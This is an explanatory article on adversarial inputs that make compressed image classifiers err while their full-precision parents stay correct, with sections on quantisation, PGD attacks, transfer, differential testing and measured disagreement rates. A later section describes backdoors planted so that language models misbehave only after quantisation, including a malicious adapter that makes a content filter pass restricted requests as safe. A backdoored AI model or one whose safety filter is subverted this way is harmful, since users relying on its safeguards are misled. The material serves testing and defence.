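# Adversarial inputs that make a compressed model disagree with its full-precision parent

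## Compressed models and adversarial inputs

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) designed noise, too faint for a person to see, to make two versions of an image classifier disagree: the original, which runs on a server, and an 8-bit version, which runs on a small device. Without the noise, both correctly labelled a photograph of a pineapple, with 100.0% and 98.5% confidence respectively. With the noise, the original still labelled it a pineapple, with 76.1% confidence, but the 8-bit version labelled it a cairn (a man-made pile of stones), with 79.2% confidence.

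The parent is the original model, which runs on a server and stores its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as 32-bit floating-point values. The device version is a copy of the parent, compressed to fit the memory, power and speed limits of a phone or camera. Compression loses information, so the copy computes a slightly different function, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the two models give different answers.

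Firms often keep many compressed copies of one parent model. Hao and colleagues cite an estimate by Facebook that the devices running its models contain more than 2,000 distinct chips, spread over tens of thousands of phone and tablet models. A firm may need thousands of compressed versions of each parent to serve such a range. Devices also come online irregularly, so older copies stay in use after newer ones exist. Since every copy has close to the parent's average accuracy, operators typically validate and debug only the parent. The evidence for this is mostly the workflow of popular machine-learning frameworks, not a count of firms, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. Where operators do work this way, an engineer who investigates a complaint about the pineapple image runs it on the parent, gets the right answer and finds nothing to fix. To trace the fault, the engineer would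 have to run the image on copy after copy, some of which the firm may have to generate again first.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The usual scheme lays an evenly spaced grid over a range of values and replaces each value with the nearest grid point. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the version that TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running models on phones, adopted:

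r = S(q − Z)

Here q is the stored integer and r is the real number it stands for. The scale S is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero-point Z is the integer that stands for exactly 0.

Quantization with a scale of 0.01 and a zero-point of 0 divides the weight 0.347 by the scale to get 34.7 and rounds it to the integer 35, which the device reads back as 0.35. The error is 0.003. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) note in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that this error never exceeds half the scale if the value is within the grid's range. But a signed 8-bit integer runs only from −128 to 127, so a weight of 1.5 comes back as 1.27, the largest value on this grid. A larger scale would cover the outlier but make the grid coarser for every other weight. In return for these errors, the model needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one and, by the white paper's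 estimate, a sixteenth of the computation for matrix multiplication.

Jacob and colleagues also quantise the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. A weight's rounding error is fixed once the compressed copy exists, but an activation's rounding error depends on the input, so an attacker who controls the input has some influence over it.

An engineer can quantise after training or during it. Quantisation after training rounds the finished parent, with little or no data and no retraining. Nagel and colleagues found that this was usually enough to produce 8-bit copies with close to full accuracy. Jacob and colleagues had reported that simple rounding after training worked well for large models but made small ones much less accurate. One cause was that the weights in different channels of a layer can share a single scale even though their ranges differ by a factor of more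 than 100. On the grid above, a channel whose weights all lie between −0.0127 and 0.0127 can use only the integers −1, 0 and 1.

Quantisation-aware training takes more work than quantisation after training because it needs labelled data and further training, but it lets the model adapt to the rounding. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* that it often recovers the accuracy that quantisation after training loses, especially at 4 bits. The training program keeps every weight in full precision and simulates rounding on each forward pass by moving weights and activations to the grid, then converting them back to floating-point numbers. If the grid has steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.347 becomes the integer 35, and the network computes with 0.35. The program then uses the network's error to calculate a correction, which it applies to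 0.347. If the correction adds 0.001, the integer stays at 35, but further small corrections accumulate, and when the weight passes 0.355 the integer becomes 36. A program that kept only the integers would lose these small corrections. The compressed model differs from its parent by more than rounding, because training has also changed the underlying weights.

Rounding interferes with training, which relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss (a number that measures the model's error) changes as the weight changes. If a weight changes from 0.347 to 0.348, its rounded value is still 0.35, so the loss stays the same and the rate is zero. At the threshold between two rounded values, the rate is undefined. The program therefore can't use the exact gradient to adjust the weights.

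The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which studied neurons with hard on-off outputs. The program rounds on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats rounding as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, so the gradient computed at 0.35 is applied unchanged to 0.347. In the form that Song and colleagues give, the program sets the gradient to zero for values beyond the ends of the grid. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the estimator as the backbone of quantisation-aware training. The approximation is coarse, however, and *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable updates, especially at very low bit-widths,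 to the mismatch between true rounding and its approximation.

An attacker has the same problem, because the attacks described below need the gradient with respect to the input, and in the copy that gradient has to pass through every rounding step. A version of the copy with simulated rounding and a straight-through estimator provides a usable gradient, but the integer model on the device generally does not. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that PyTorch, a common training library, stops with an error when a program requests the gradient of an integer array. It also points out that deployment libraries such as TensorFlow Lite usually give access only to the final outputs.

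### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained the remaining connections. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) counts removing the smallest weights among the simplest and most effective pruning rules, although a weight's size is only a crude guide to its importance. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Han and colleagues cut the parameters from 61 million to 6.7 million, and the error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. Retraining was essential, because without it accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections remained, rather than about a tenth.

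Retraining a pruned model changes its remaining weights, so it differs from its parent in more than the weights that were removed. The two models can misclassify different images even when their error rates match to a hundredth of a percentage point.

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it to reduce a small network's test errors on handwritten digits from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the large network. An attacker can use the same procedure to build a stand-in for a model they cannot access directly.

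### Adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

An adversarial input looks almost the same as a natural input, but a model classifies it wrongly. Researchers make "almost the same" precise with a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most an attacker may change any pixel. Hao and colleagues set ε to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, which people generally cannot see. A limit on each pixel is only a rough substitute for human perception. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used this kind of bound and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

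An attack raises the loss by changing the image's pixel values while the model's weights stay fixed. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. It finds whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, then moves the value by the full ε in that direction. Changing one value has little effect on the loss, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the effects of changing them add up.

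Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

- xₜ is the image after t steps. The attack starts from the original image x, or from a random point within the bound.
- θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and y for the correct label.
- L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image: one number for each pixel value.
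- sign keeps only the direction of each of those numbers, +1 or −1.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection. It moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted one.

With a step size of 1 and a bound of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after eight steps if the gradient keeps the same sign, and the projection then holds it there. If changes in the other pixels flip the sign after the fifth step, the pixel moves back toward 100, which the one-step method cannot do. Hao and colleagues used this step size and bound, with at most 20 steps.

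PGD became the standard attack partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much stronger adversarial inputs. The conjecture is based on two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10, and concerns the loss of one model. PGD's formula has no term for a second model, so using it to attack a compressed model does nothing to preserve the parent's correct answer.

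### Transfer

In that case, the effect on the parent depends on transfer, the tendency of inputs made against one model to mislead another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that disrupts a pattern in one model also disrupts it in the others.

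Researchers can estimate how similar two models are in this respect without running an attack. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients on the same input, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The higher the cosine, the more similar the perturbations that attacks on the two models produce. The cosine is only a relative measure of how well an attack will transfer, because success also depends on the size of the target model's gradients.

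A compressed copy is derived from its parent, so one would expect adversarial inputs to transfer strongly between them. Hao and colleagues found that PGD attacks on a quantised copy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also caused errors in the parent. Such transfer makes it harder for an attacker to stay hidden, because an operator who checks the input on the parent may well notice the attack.

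Adversarial inputs often transfer between models, but not always. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which they do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that inputs from plain PGD transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers and more strongly among adversarially trained ones. Neither result covers a parent model and its compressed copy, which have much more in common.

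*David and Goliath* (2024) compares 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit models and concludes that quantisation misaligns their gradients, which makes attacks transfer less successfully. As the perturbation grew, accuracy declined smoothly in the 32-bit and 16-bit models but fell in jumps in the 8-bit model, each after the perturbation passed some threshold. Rounding can wipe out a small perturbation and amplify a larger one, and the outcome varied a good deal with the attack and the model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) cites earlier work showing that some perturbations fail to transfer because they sit on sharp peaks of the loss that exist in one model and not in the other. Most attackers want perturbations that transfer, but an attacker who wants the compressed model to err while its parent stays right would look for ones that fail in this way.

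### Differential testing

Software engineers already used differential testing for this kind of search. It runs two implementations of the same function on the same input and compares the outputs. If they agree, the tester alters the input and tries again. The tester doesn't need to know the right output in advance, because each implementation serves as a check on the other. Differential testing has exposed security flaws in programs that verify SSL certificates, the credentials that websites use to prove their identity. In 2017, DeepXplore applied the method to neural networks by searching for input changes, such as rotation or extra brightness, that made two models disagree.

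A compressed model is supposed to compute what its parent computes, so the pair suits the method well. The inputs on which they differ make up a much smaller space than the full range of either model's behavior, which is why Hao and colleagues built their attack on a loss that combines the outputs of both. Random changes would rarely find such inputs, so the attacker needs to guide the search with gradients if they are available, and otherwise with the models' outputs.

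Tian and colleagues use differential testing for quality control before release. In one of their examples, LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, correctly labels two images of a handwritten 4, but its quantised copy labels one 9 and the other 6. When the models disagree, a tester needs the true label to tell which is wrong. A developer may want to know about errors in either model, whereas the attacker in the pineapple example needs the copy to be wrong and the parent to be right.

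## What counts as a successful attack, and who could mount one

To state the attacker's goal exactly, write f(x) for the parent's top label on an image x, and g(x) for the copy's. The attacker starts from an image that both models label correctly, so that f(x) = g(x) = y, and looks for a change δ that meets these conditions:

- |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, which keeps the change within the perturbation bound
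- f(x + δ) = y, so the parent is still right
- g(x + δ) ≠ y, so the copy is wrong

Without the starting condition, an attacker could claim credit for images that the copy already got wrong. Hao and colleagues therefore chose test images in advance that all the relevant models labelled correctly. Each test set held 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Their success rates describe images that the models handle well, not a random sample. They also checked the size of the change with DSSIM, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person, where 0 means identical. Every attacked image scored below 0.0092.

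If an attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the last condition becomes g(x + δ) = t, which is harder to meet. When Hao and colleagues tried a simple version of this attack on a face-recognition model that could identify 150 people, they could narrow the copy's wrong answers to about eight people on average, but not to one.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the attacker has altered the image, each model is either right or wrong about it.

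| Parent | Copy | Who wants this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The operator |
| Wrong | Wrong | An attacker who wants one input to mislead many models |
| Right | Wrong | An attacker who wants the copy to err without the parent revealing it (a differential attack) |
| Wrong | Right | An attacker whose target is the model on the server |

An attacker who runs PGD on the compressed copy accepts any input that the copy gets wrong, even if the parent gets it wrong too, whereas a tester may want any input on which the two models disagree, whichever one is wrong. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. It searches separately for prompts that make only the FP16 version comply with a harmful request and for prompts that make only the BF16 version comply. Prompts that affected only the BF16 version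 took more effort to find. Because the success rate in one direction doesn't predict the rate in the other, a paper needs to state which direction it measured.

### Measures of success

Hao and colleagues' main measure is the top-1 success rate, the share of images that the compressed model classifies incorrectly and its parent classifies correctly after the attack.

Their top-5 success rate is stricter because the copy's answer must fall outside the parent's five most likely labels. Suppose the parent labels a photograph "husky", with "malamute" a close second, and the attack makes the copy answer "malamute". The attack has only swapped two close candidates, which counts as a top-1 success but not a top-5 success. The top-5 rate also depends on the number of labels. Five labels are 0.5% of ImageNet's 1,000 but 3.3% of the 150 people in the face-recognition test, which Hao and colleagues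 suggest is the likely reason their top-5 rates were lower on faces.

The confidence delta is the parent's confidence in the correct label minus the copy's, both on the attacked image. In the pineapple example, the parent gave "pineapple" 76.1%. The copy gave "cairn" 79.2%, which left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the delta was at least 55.3 percentage points. Both models can be right despite a large delta. If the parent gives the correct label 95% and the copy gives it 55%, the delta is 40 points. Even on unattacked images, quantisation produced an average delta of 7.9 points.

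Success against the copy alone ignores the parent altogether and counts every image that the copy gets wrong. It is close to what most papers on adversarial inputs report, and it can be badly misleading here. Take two invented attacks, each on the same 100 images:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 2 | 5 |
| Both models wrong | 58 | 3 |
| Only the copy wrong | 40 | 92 |
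| Only the parent wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Success against the copy alone | 98% | 95% |
| Top-1 success | 40% | 92% |

Attack A misleads the copy on 58 + 40 = 98 images, but the parent is also wrong on 58 of them, so an operator who reran those images on the parent would find the errors. Attack B misleads the copy slightly less often but escapes this check far more often. The figures for attack A are invented but plausible. PGD scored 98.7% and about 41% on these two measures when Hao and colleagues ran it on a quantised ResNet50.

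### Triggering inputs

Tian and colleagues set a weaker requirement. Their search starts from an image on which the two models agree and succeeds once it finds an altered version x′ with f(x′) ≠ g(x′). The search ignores the true label, so a triggering input may be one that only the parent gets wrong, or one that both get wrong in different ways, such as a handwritten 4 that the parent labels 9 and the copy labels 6. Neither kind helps an attacker who needs the parent to answer correctly so that the attack goes unnoticed.

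The search also has no perturbation bound, so it can blur the image, add noise or set random pixels to arbitrary values, as long as each pixel value stays between 0 and 255. It can keep altering the same image for up to 180 seconds, and the starting image counts as a success if the search finds even one triggering input.

By this count, Tian and colleagues' tool scored 100% on all 21 of their pairs of models, while Hao and colleagues' gradient attack on quantised copies had a top-1 rate of 92.3% to 97%. The tool is not necessarily the stronger attack, because Hao and colleagues kept to a tight perturbation bound and few steps, and counted an image only if the parent was still right. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same models under the same bound and count only the copy's errors.

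Even a single measure can give very different results on different pairs of models. Tian and colleagues used two ordinary single-model attacks to make adversarial inputs for three compressed digit classifiers, and on average only 18.6 of 10,000 were triggering inputs. Hao and colleagues used PGD, also a single-model attack, and it fooled the copy but not the parent on 30.2% to 50.9% of their photographs. One possible reason is that recognising digits is an easy task, so parent and copy differ little. The quantised digit classifiers that Tian and colleagues list match their parents' accuracy to within 0.02 percentage points. This explanation is only a guess, because the attacks also differed.

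### What the attacker has access to

How hard the attack is depends on what the attacker can get hold of. Hao and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | Usual name | What the attacker has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | White-box | Nothing, since both models' gradients are available |
| Weights of the copy only | Semi-black-box | The parent, for which the attacker trains a surrogate |
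| Outputs only | Black-box | The gradients of both models, either with two surrogates or with a search by trial and error |

An outsider can sometimes get white-box access to the parent model. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues pointed out in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) that many applications take a pre-trained model from a public or private source and then compress it. If a firm compresses a public model without training it further, anyone can download the parent. If the firm trains it further first, an outsider has only a close relative of the parent. Hao and colleagues made their own parent models by training public ones further.

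Someone with access only to outputs may be able to query both models or just the compressed copy. A developer who tests a copy before release can run both, and Tian and colleagues' tool relies on this because it compares the probabilities that the two models assign. An outsider with a phone can run the copy but usually not the parent, so they can't directly check that the parent is still right. Hao and colleagues' black-box attacker is in this position.

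Someone who owns the device can't always get the weights in a usable form. Tian and colleagues mention software that compresses a model on the fly, and special hardware whose intermediate values nobody can read without the vendor's support.

### Testing the threat scenario

Hao and colleagues assume that the compressed model is much easier to obtain than its parent, since anyone can buy a phone but few people can break into a server. They argue that an attacker can extract each layer's weights, scales and zero-points from the model on a device and rebuild a version that provides gradients. This is plausible, but they tested it on models they had built themselves, not on a commercial product. A manufacturer could make the extraction harder by encrypting its model files.

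The attacker also needs a copy of the compressed version that the victim uses. If a firm has thousands of compressed versions of one parent, the phone that the attacker buys may run a different one, and the attack then works only if inputs built against that version transfer to the victim's.

The claim that the parent's correct answer hides the attack is more fragile, because it holds only if the operator retrieves the input, checks it on the parent, and either doesn't know what the copy answered or doesn't think it matters. If the operator never retrieves the input, every attack stays hidden and plain PGD would do just as well. If the operator logs the copy's answers along with the inputs, rerunning the inputs on the parent shows that the two models disagree, which a differential attack can't avoid.

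An operator could easily dismiss the disagreement. A customer's complaint would normally include the compressed model's answer, so the engineer would know that the device had labelled a pineapple a cairn. But compressed models also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, and the noise in this one is too faint to see, so the engineer might reasonably blame the compression and miss the attack.

Some attackers don't mind if the attack is discovered later. A burglar who needs to open a face-recognition lock only once, for example, will be inside before anyone examines the image. Such an attacker cares only about fooling the copy, and PGD's success rate on quantised copies was 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of Hao and colleagues' attack. Stealth matters most to an attacker who wants to use the attack on many devices before the operator reacts, which is the case Hao and colleagues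 have in mind. Since avoiding detection by the parent lowers the success rate so little, an attacker who has the parent, or a good surrogate for it, might as well do so even without knowing whether anyone will check.

### Attacks planted in the weights

In all of this the model is honest. The firm trained and compressed it in good faith, and only the input is hostile. Other researchers study attackers who tamper with the model itself, so that it behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, state the condition formally. Let W be the full-precision weights and Q(W) the quantised ones, x an ordinary input with correct label y, x* an input that contains the attacker's trigger, and y* the label that the attacker wants:

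- at full precision, f_W(x) = y and f_W(x*) = y
- after quantisation, f_Q(W)(x) = y and f_Q(W)(x*) = y*

On inputs with the trigger, the parent is right and the compressed copy is wrong, as in a differential attack. But here the attacker chooses the weights, so the trigger can be as crude as a white square in the corner of the image. In a differential attack, the weights are fixed and the attacker searches for a faint change to the input.

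In 2021, Hong and colleagues altered a ResNet18 so that it labelled 93.2% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. An unaltered ResNet18 scored 93.6% at both. Anyone who tested the 8-bit copy on ordinary images would notice the drop immediately. A trigger is much harder to find, because the copy works normally on inputs that don't contain it. When Yang and colleagues tested two trigger attacks on ResNet18 and CIFAR10, the trigger worked more than 97% of the time after quantisation, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 90%.

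A tampered language model may not need a trigger. Yang and colleagues tested an altered version of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and found the attacker's keyword in 92.9% of its outputs after 8-bit quantisation, compared with 0.07% for the unaltered model at full precision. *ReQOR* (2026) also considers models that start to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones after quantisation.

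The attacker doesn't have to supply the whole model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model for one task. This attacker can't alter the main model or the users' inputs, and doesn't know how the victim will quantise. One of their malicious adapters, a content filter, wrongly labelled requests from a restricted category "safe" 7.33% of the time with the full-precision model and 70.67% of the time after quantisation to NF4, a 4-bit format. The rate for a benign adapter rose from 7.33% to 7.67%. With an 8-bit model, the malicious adapter's rate was only 12.20%, so the danger depends a good deal on which format the victim chooses.

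Planted attacks exploit the same gap in testing as differential attacks. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lists conditions for their success, including that testers examine the model at full precision, that users quantise it later on their own hardware, and that the bad behaviour looks like a natural limitation of the model. A planted attack is in the model file, so a firm can guard against it by refusing files from suppliers it doesn't trust. Hong and colleagues also found that retraining the whole model consistently removed the tampering. But a differential attack leaves nothing in the weights to find, and using a trustworthy supplier doesn't protect against it.

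Low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix of weights with a simpler one that takes fewer numbers to store, can also set off a planted attack, as quantisation and pruning can. Evans and Tanner (2026) showed this on CIFAR10 in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. In the full model, their trigger produced the attacker's label about 10% of the time, which is roughly what one would expect if it had no effect, since a tenth of the images belong to the target class. After they reduced the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8, the trigger worked 96% to 98% of the time.

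Evans and Tanner also calculate how much compression such an attack needs, and this result applies to honest models as well. It uses the margin γ(x), the gap between a model's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other. If compression changes the weights by Δθ, it can turn a correct answer on x into a wrong one only if

γ(x) ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖₂

Here ‖Δθ‖₂ is the size of the change in the weights, and L limits how fast the scores can move as the weights change. For one image with a margin of 2.55, pruning 10% of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, which is below the margin and so rules out a change of answer. At 11% it was 5.40, which no longer ruled out a change, and the answer flipped at 17%. Evans and Tanner estimated L numerically, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate.

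If an honest copy differs from its parent only in its weights, the same inequality must hold at x + δ whenever a differential attack succeeds. Rounded activations add a further difference that the formula leaves out. The attacker can't change Δθ, but can look for an altered image on which the parent is right by only a small margin, or on which the scores are unusually sensitive to the weights, so that the compression is enough to make the copy wrong. The pineapple example fits this, since the noise also lowered the parent's confidence.

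## How often a compressed copy disagrees with its parent before any attack

A tester can take the first measurement without attacking anything, by running both models on ordinary test images and counting how often their answers differ. Comparing accuracies is not enough, as the counts that Hao and colleagues made in 2022 for three ImageNet classifiers and their 8-bit copies show:

| Model | Parent's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Only the copy wrong | Only the parent wrong | One right, one wrong |
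|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The counts fit a test set of 30,000 photographs. The compressed copy of ResNet50 made 1,510 new mistakes and gave 925 new correct answers, so its number of correct answers fell by 1,510 − 925 = 585, or 2.0% of the test set. But the two versions differed in correctness on 1,510 + 925 = 2,435 photographs, or 8.1%.

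The 8.1% figure leaves out photographs that both versions got wrong in different ways. Both were wrong on about a quarter of the photographs, but Hao and colleagues don't report how often the two wrong labels matched, so the full rate of natural disagreement could be anywhere from 8.1% to about 33%.

The 1,510 photographs are about 7% of those the parent labelled correctly. An engineer comparing the two versions will therefore find many cases in which the parent is right and the copy is wrong, even without an attack.

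Pruning caused much more disagreement. Hao and colleagues pruned the same three architectures to a third of their original size, and quantised some of the pruned copies as well. On 17.1% to 33.5% of photographs, either the copy or its parent was right and the other was wrong.

Tian and colleagues list far lower rates for three 8-bit copies taken from DiffChaser, an earlier testing tool. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, two small digit classifiers, disagreed with their copies on 9 and 5 of 10,000 test images (0.09% and 0.05%). ResNet-20, which classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, disagreed on 62 of 10,000 (0.62%). These percentages come from the counts because the paper misprints some of its own. All three copies matched their parents' accuracy to a hundredth of a percentage point.

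The two models' accuracies set a lower limit on how often they disagree, because a copy that is 2 points less accurate than its parent must differ from it on at least 2% of images. They set no useful upper limit unless both models are nearly perfect. Tian and colleagues argue that disagreements on test data must be rare, since a large number would probably show up as a clear difference in accuracy, but the ImageNet counts are a good reason to doubt this.

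### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the contrast comes from the difficulty of the task. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. LeNet-5 and its copy are each wrong on 1.19% of digits, which caps their disagreement at 2.4%. For the ImageNet ResNet50, the cap is 57.8%. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, many of which look alike, so a small change in the scores is more likely to change the top label.

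Retraining may also cause some of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues gave each copy two epochs of quantisation-aware training (two passes through 20,000 images), which changed the underlying weights as well as rounding them. They noticed that more epochs did not improve accuracy further but made parent and copy agree less. This suggests that some of the 8.1% comes from the training, though it doesn't show how much.

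A tester could separate the effects of rounding and training by making two more models from the same parent. The first would be the parent rounded to 8 bits with no further training, and its disagreement with the parent would measure the effect of rounding alone. The second would be the parent trained for two more epochs on the same 20,000 images in the same order, without simulated rounding, to measure the effect of training alone. The two rates needn't add up to 8.1%, since both changes can affect the same images. Repeating the training with the images in a different order would also help, because training runs differ by chance. Hao and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

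Rounding without retraining can certainly produce rates of several per cent. Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, compressed eight architectures on four datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR10, wildlife photographs from camera traps, and film reviews. They used TensorFlow Lite and Apple's equivalent, CoreML, and in the main experiment they did not retrain after compression. Their project page dates from 2023, so both tools may behave differently now. These are some of their 8-bit results on ordinary test images:

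| Model and data | Tool | Change in accuracy (points) | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | TensorFlow Lite | 0.04 | 456 of 10,000 (4.6%) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | CoreML | 0.36 | 181 of 10,000 (1.8%) |
| ResNet50, wildlife | TensorFlow Lite | 0.00 | 326 of 8,154 (4.0%) |
| ResNet50, wildlife | CoreML | −0.21 | 226 of 8,154 (2.8%) |
| DenseNet-121, wildlife | TensorFlow Lite | −18.96 | 2,830 of 8,154 (34.7%) |

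The ResNet-20 rows suggest that 8-bit compression has no single disagreement rate. With the same architecture and dataset, TensorFlow Lite produced 62 disagreements for the pair that Tian and colleagues list and 456 for the pair here. The two parents differ, and the one with more disagreements is less accurate (87.4% against 91.2%), so it probably classifies more images with low confidence. The tool also matters, since CoreML produced 181 disagreements with that same parent. Testers therefore have to measure disagreements for the pair they will ship.

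The compressed DenseNet loses 19 points of accuracy, which is the kind of severe damage that quantisation-aware training is meant to repair. Retraining may therefore add disagreement in one pair of models and remove it in another, which makes the missing comparisons more important.

Hu and colleagues found that quantisation-aware training generally led to fewer disagreements. This and the seemingly contradictory result from Hao and colleagues can both be true, because the two groups compared different pairs of models. Hu and colleagues used the method to train the parent itself and then compressed it, so only rounding separated the two models. Hao and colleagues compared the retrained copy with the parent from before retraining. Simulated rounding makes a model less sensitive to rounding, but the training also moves it away from the version that the operator still uses for debugging.

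### The matched-noise control

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether rounding affects a model differently from other changes of the same size. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 8,398 questions, nearly all with four options. They measured the average size of the error that 4-bit rounding causes in each weight matrix, then added random noise of the same size to the 16-bit weights. They compared the answers of every altered model with those of an 8-bit copy.

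Rounding the weights changed 50.6% of the answers. Random noise of the same size as the rounding error changed 52.1% on average over three draws when matched for each weight matrix, and 61.0% on average over two draws when matched within each group of 128 weights. Single draws ranged from 45% to 68%, so the gap between rounding and noise could be due to chance. On this model, how far the weights move seems to matter more than whether rounding or noise moves them.

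This result doesn't show how much of the 8.1% on ImageNet came from retraining, because the experiment didn't include any. It does make it plausible that retraining contributed, since retraining also changes the weights. But retraining moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, unlike random noise, so a movement of the same size could change more answers or fewer. The evidence is also thin, coming from one small model and five noisy copies, all damaged enough to cut accuracy from 49.5% to between 30% and 40% on average.

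*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a related test that adds noise to the output scores instead of the weights. The test matches the noise to real compression by KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have shifted. At equal divergence, the noise changed slightly more answers than real compression did, with a median difference of 14%.

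### The margin condition

Whatever moves the scores, an answer can change only if they move far enough to overcome the parent's margin, the gap between its top score and the runner-up. Write sₖ for the parent's score for label k and s′ₖ for the copy's score on the same input, and suppose that compression moves no score by more than η:

|s′ₖ − sₖ| ≤ η for every label k

Let a be the parent's answer and m its margin, so that sₐ − sₖ ≥ m for every other label k. In the worst case, the score for a falls by η while a rival's score rises by η:

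s′ₐ − s′ₖ ≥ (sₐ − η) − (sₖ + η) ≥ m − 2η

If m is greater than 2η, the right-hand side is positive, so the copy must also answer a. The two models can therefore disagree only where m ≤ 2η.

For example, a digit classifier might score an image 0.50 for "4", 0.44 for "9" and 0.06 for the other digits together. If compression moves each score by at most η = 0.04, the answer can change, because the margin of 0.06 is less than 2η = 0.08. A copy that gives 0.46 for "4" and 0.48 for "9" has moved each of those scores by 0.04 and now answers "9". On a clearer image, with 0.70 for "4" and 0.20 for "9", the same copy would give at worst 0.66 for "4" and 0.24 for "9", so its answer would stay "4".

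A margin of at most 2η is necessary for disagreement but not sufficient. On the first image, a copy that gives 0.49 and 0.43 still answers "4", since both scores have fallen together. The share of images with such a margin is therefore an upper bound on the disagreement rate, and the true rate may be well below it.

Evans and Tanner's inequality, from the previous section, has the same form, but it estimates the movement of the scores from the change in the weights. A tester who can run both models can measure that movement directly. But the largest movement on a test set is weak evidence of how far the scores move on other inputs. An attacker can search those inputs for a larger η as well as a small margin.

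Inputs can have small margins without anyone intending to mislead the copy. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) study advice to people a model has rejected, such as which small change to an application would get it approved. The smallest change that works takes the person just across the parent's decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. On ADULT, a standard dataset of census records, 12.1% of the changes that worked on the full-precision model failed on a copy quantised for accuracy alone.

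### Where disagreements fall

Hu and colleagues tested whether disagreements cluster where the margin between the top two probabilities is small. For each model, they collected the inputs on which parent and copy disagreed, added an equal number on which the two agreed, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using one measure of uncertainty. They compared four such measures, and the margin separated the groups best in 27 of 30 cases.

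They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disagreement looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen agreement. Random guessing gives 50%. The margin's AUC was above 90% in 23 of the 30 cases, but only 63% for one DenseNet. The perfect scores on film reviews mean little because those models had only a handful of disagreements.

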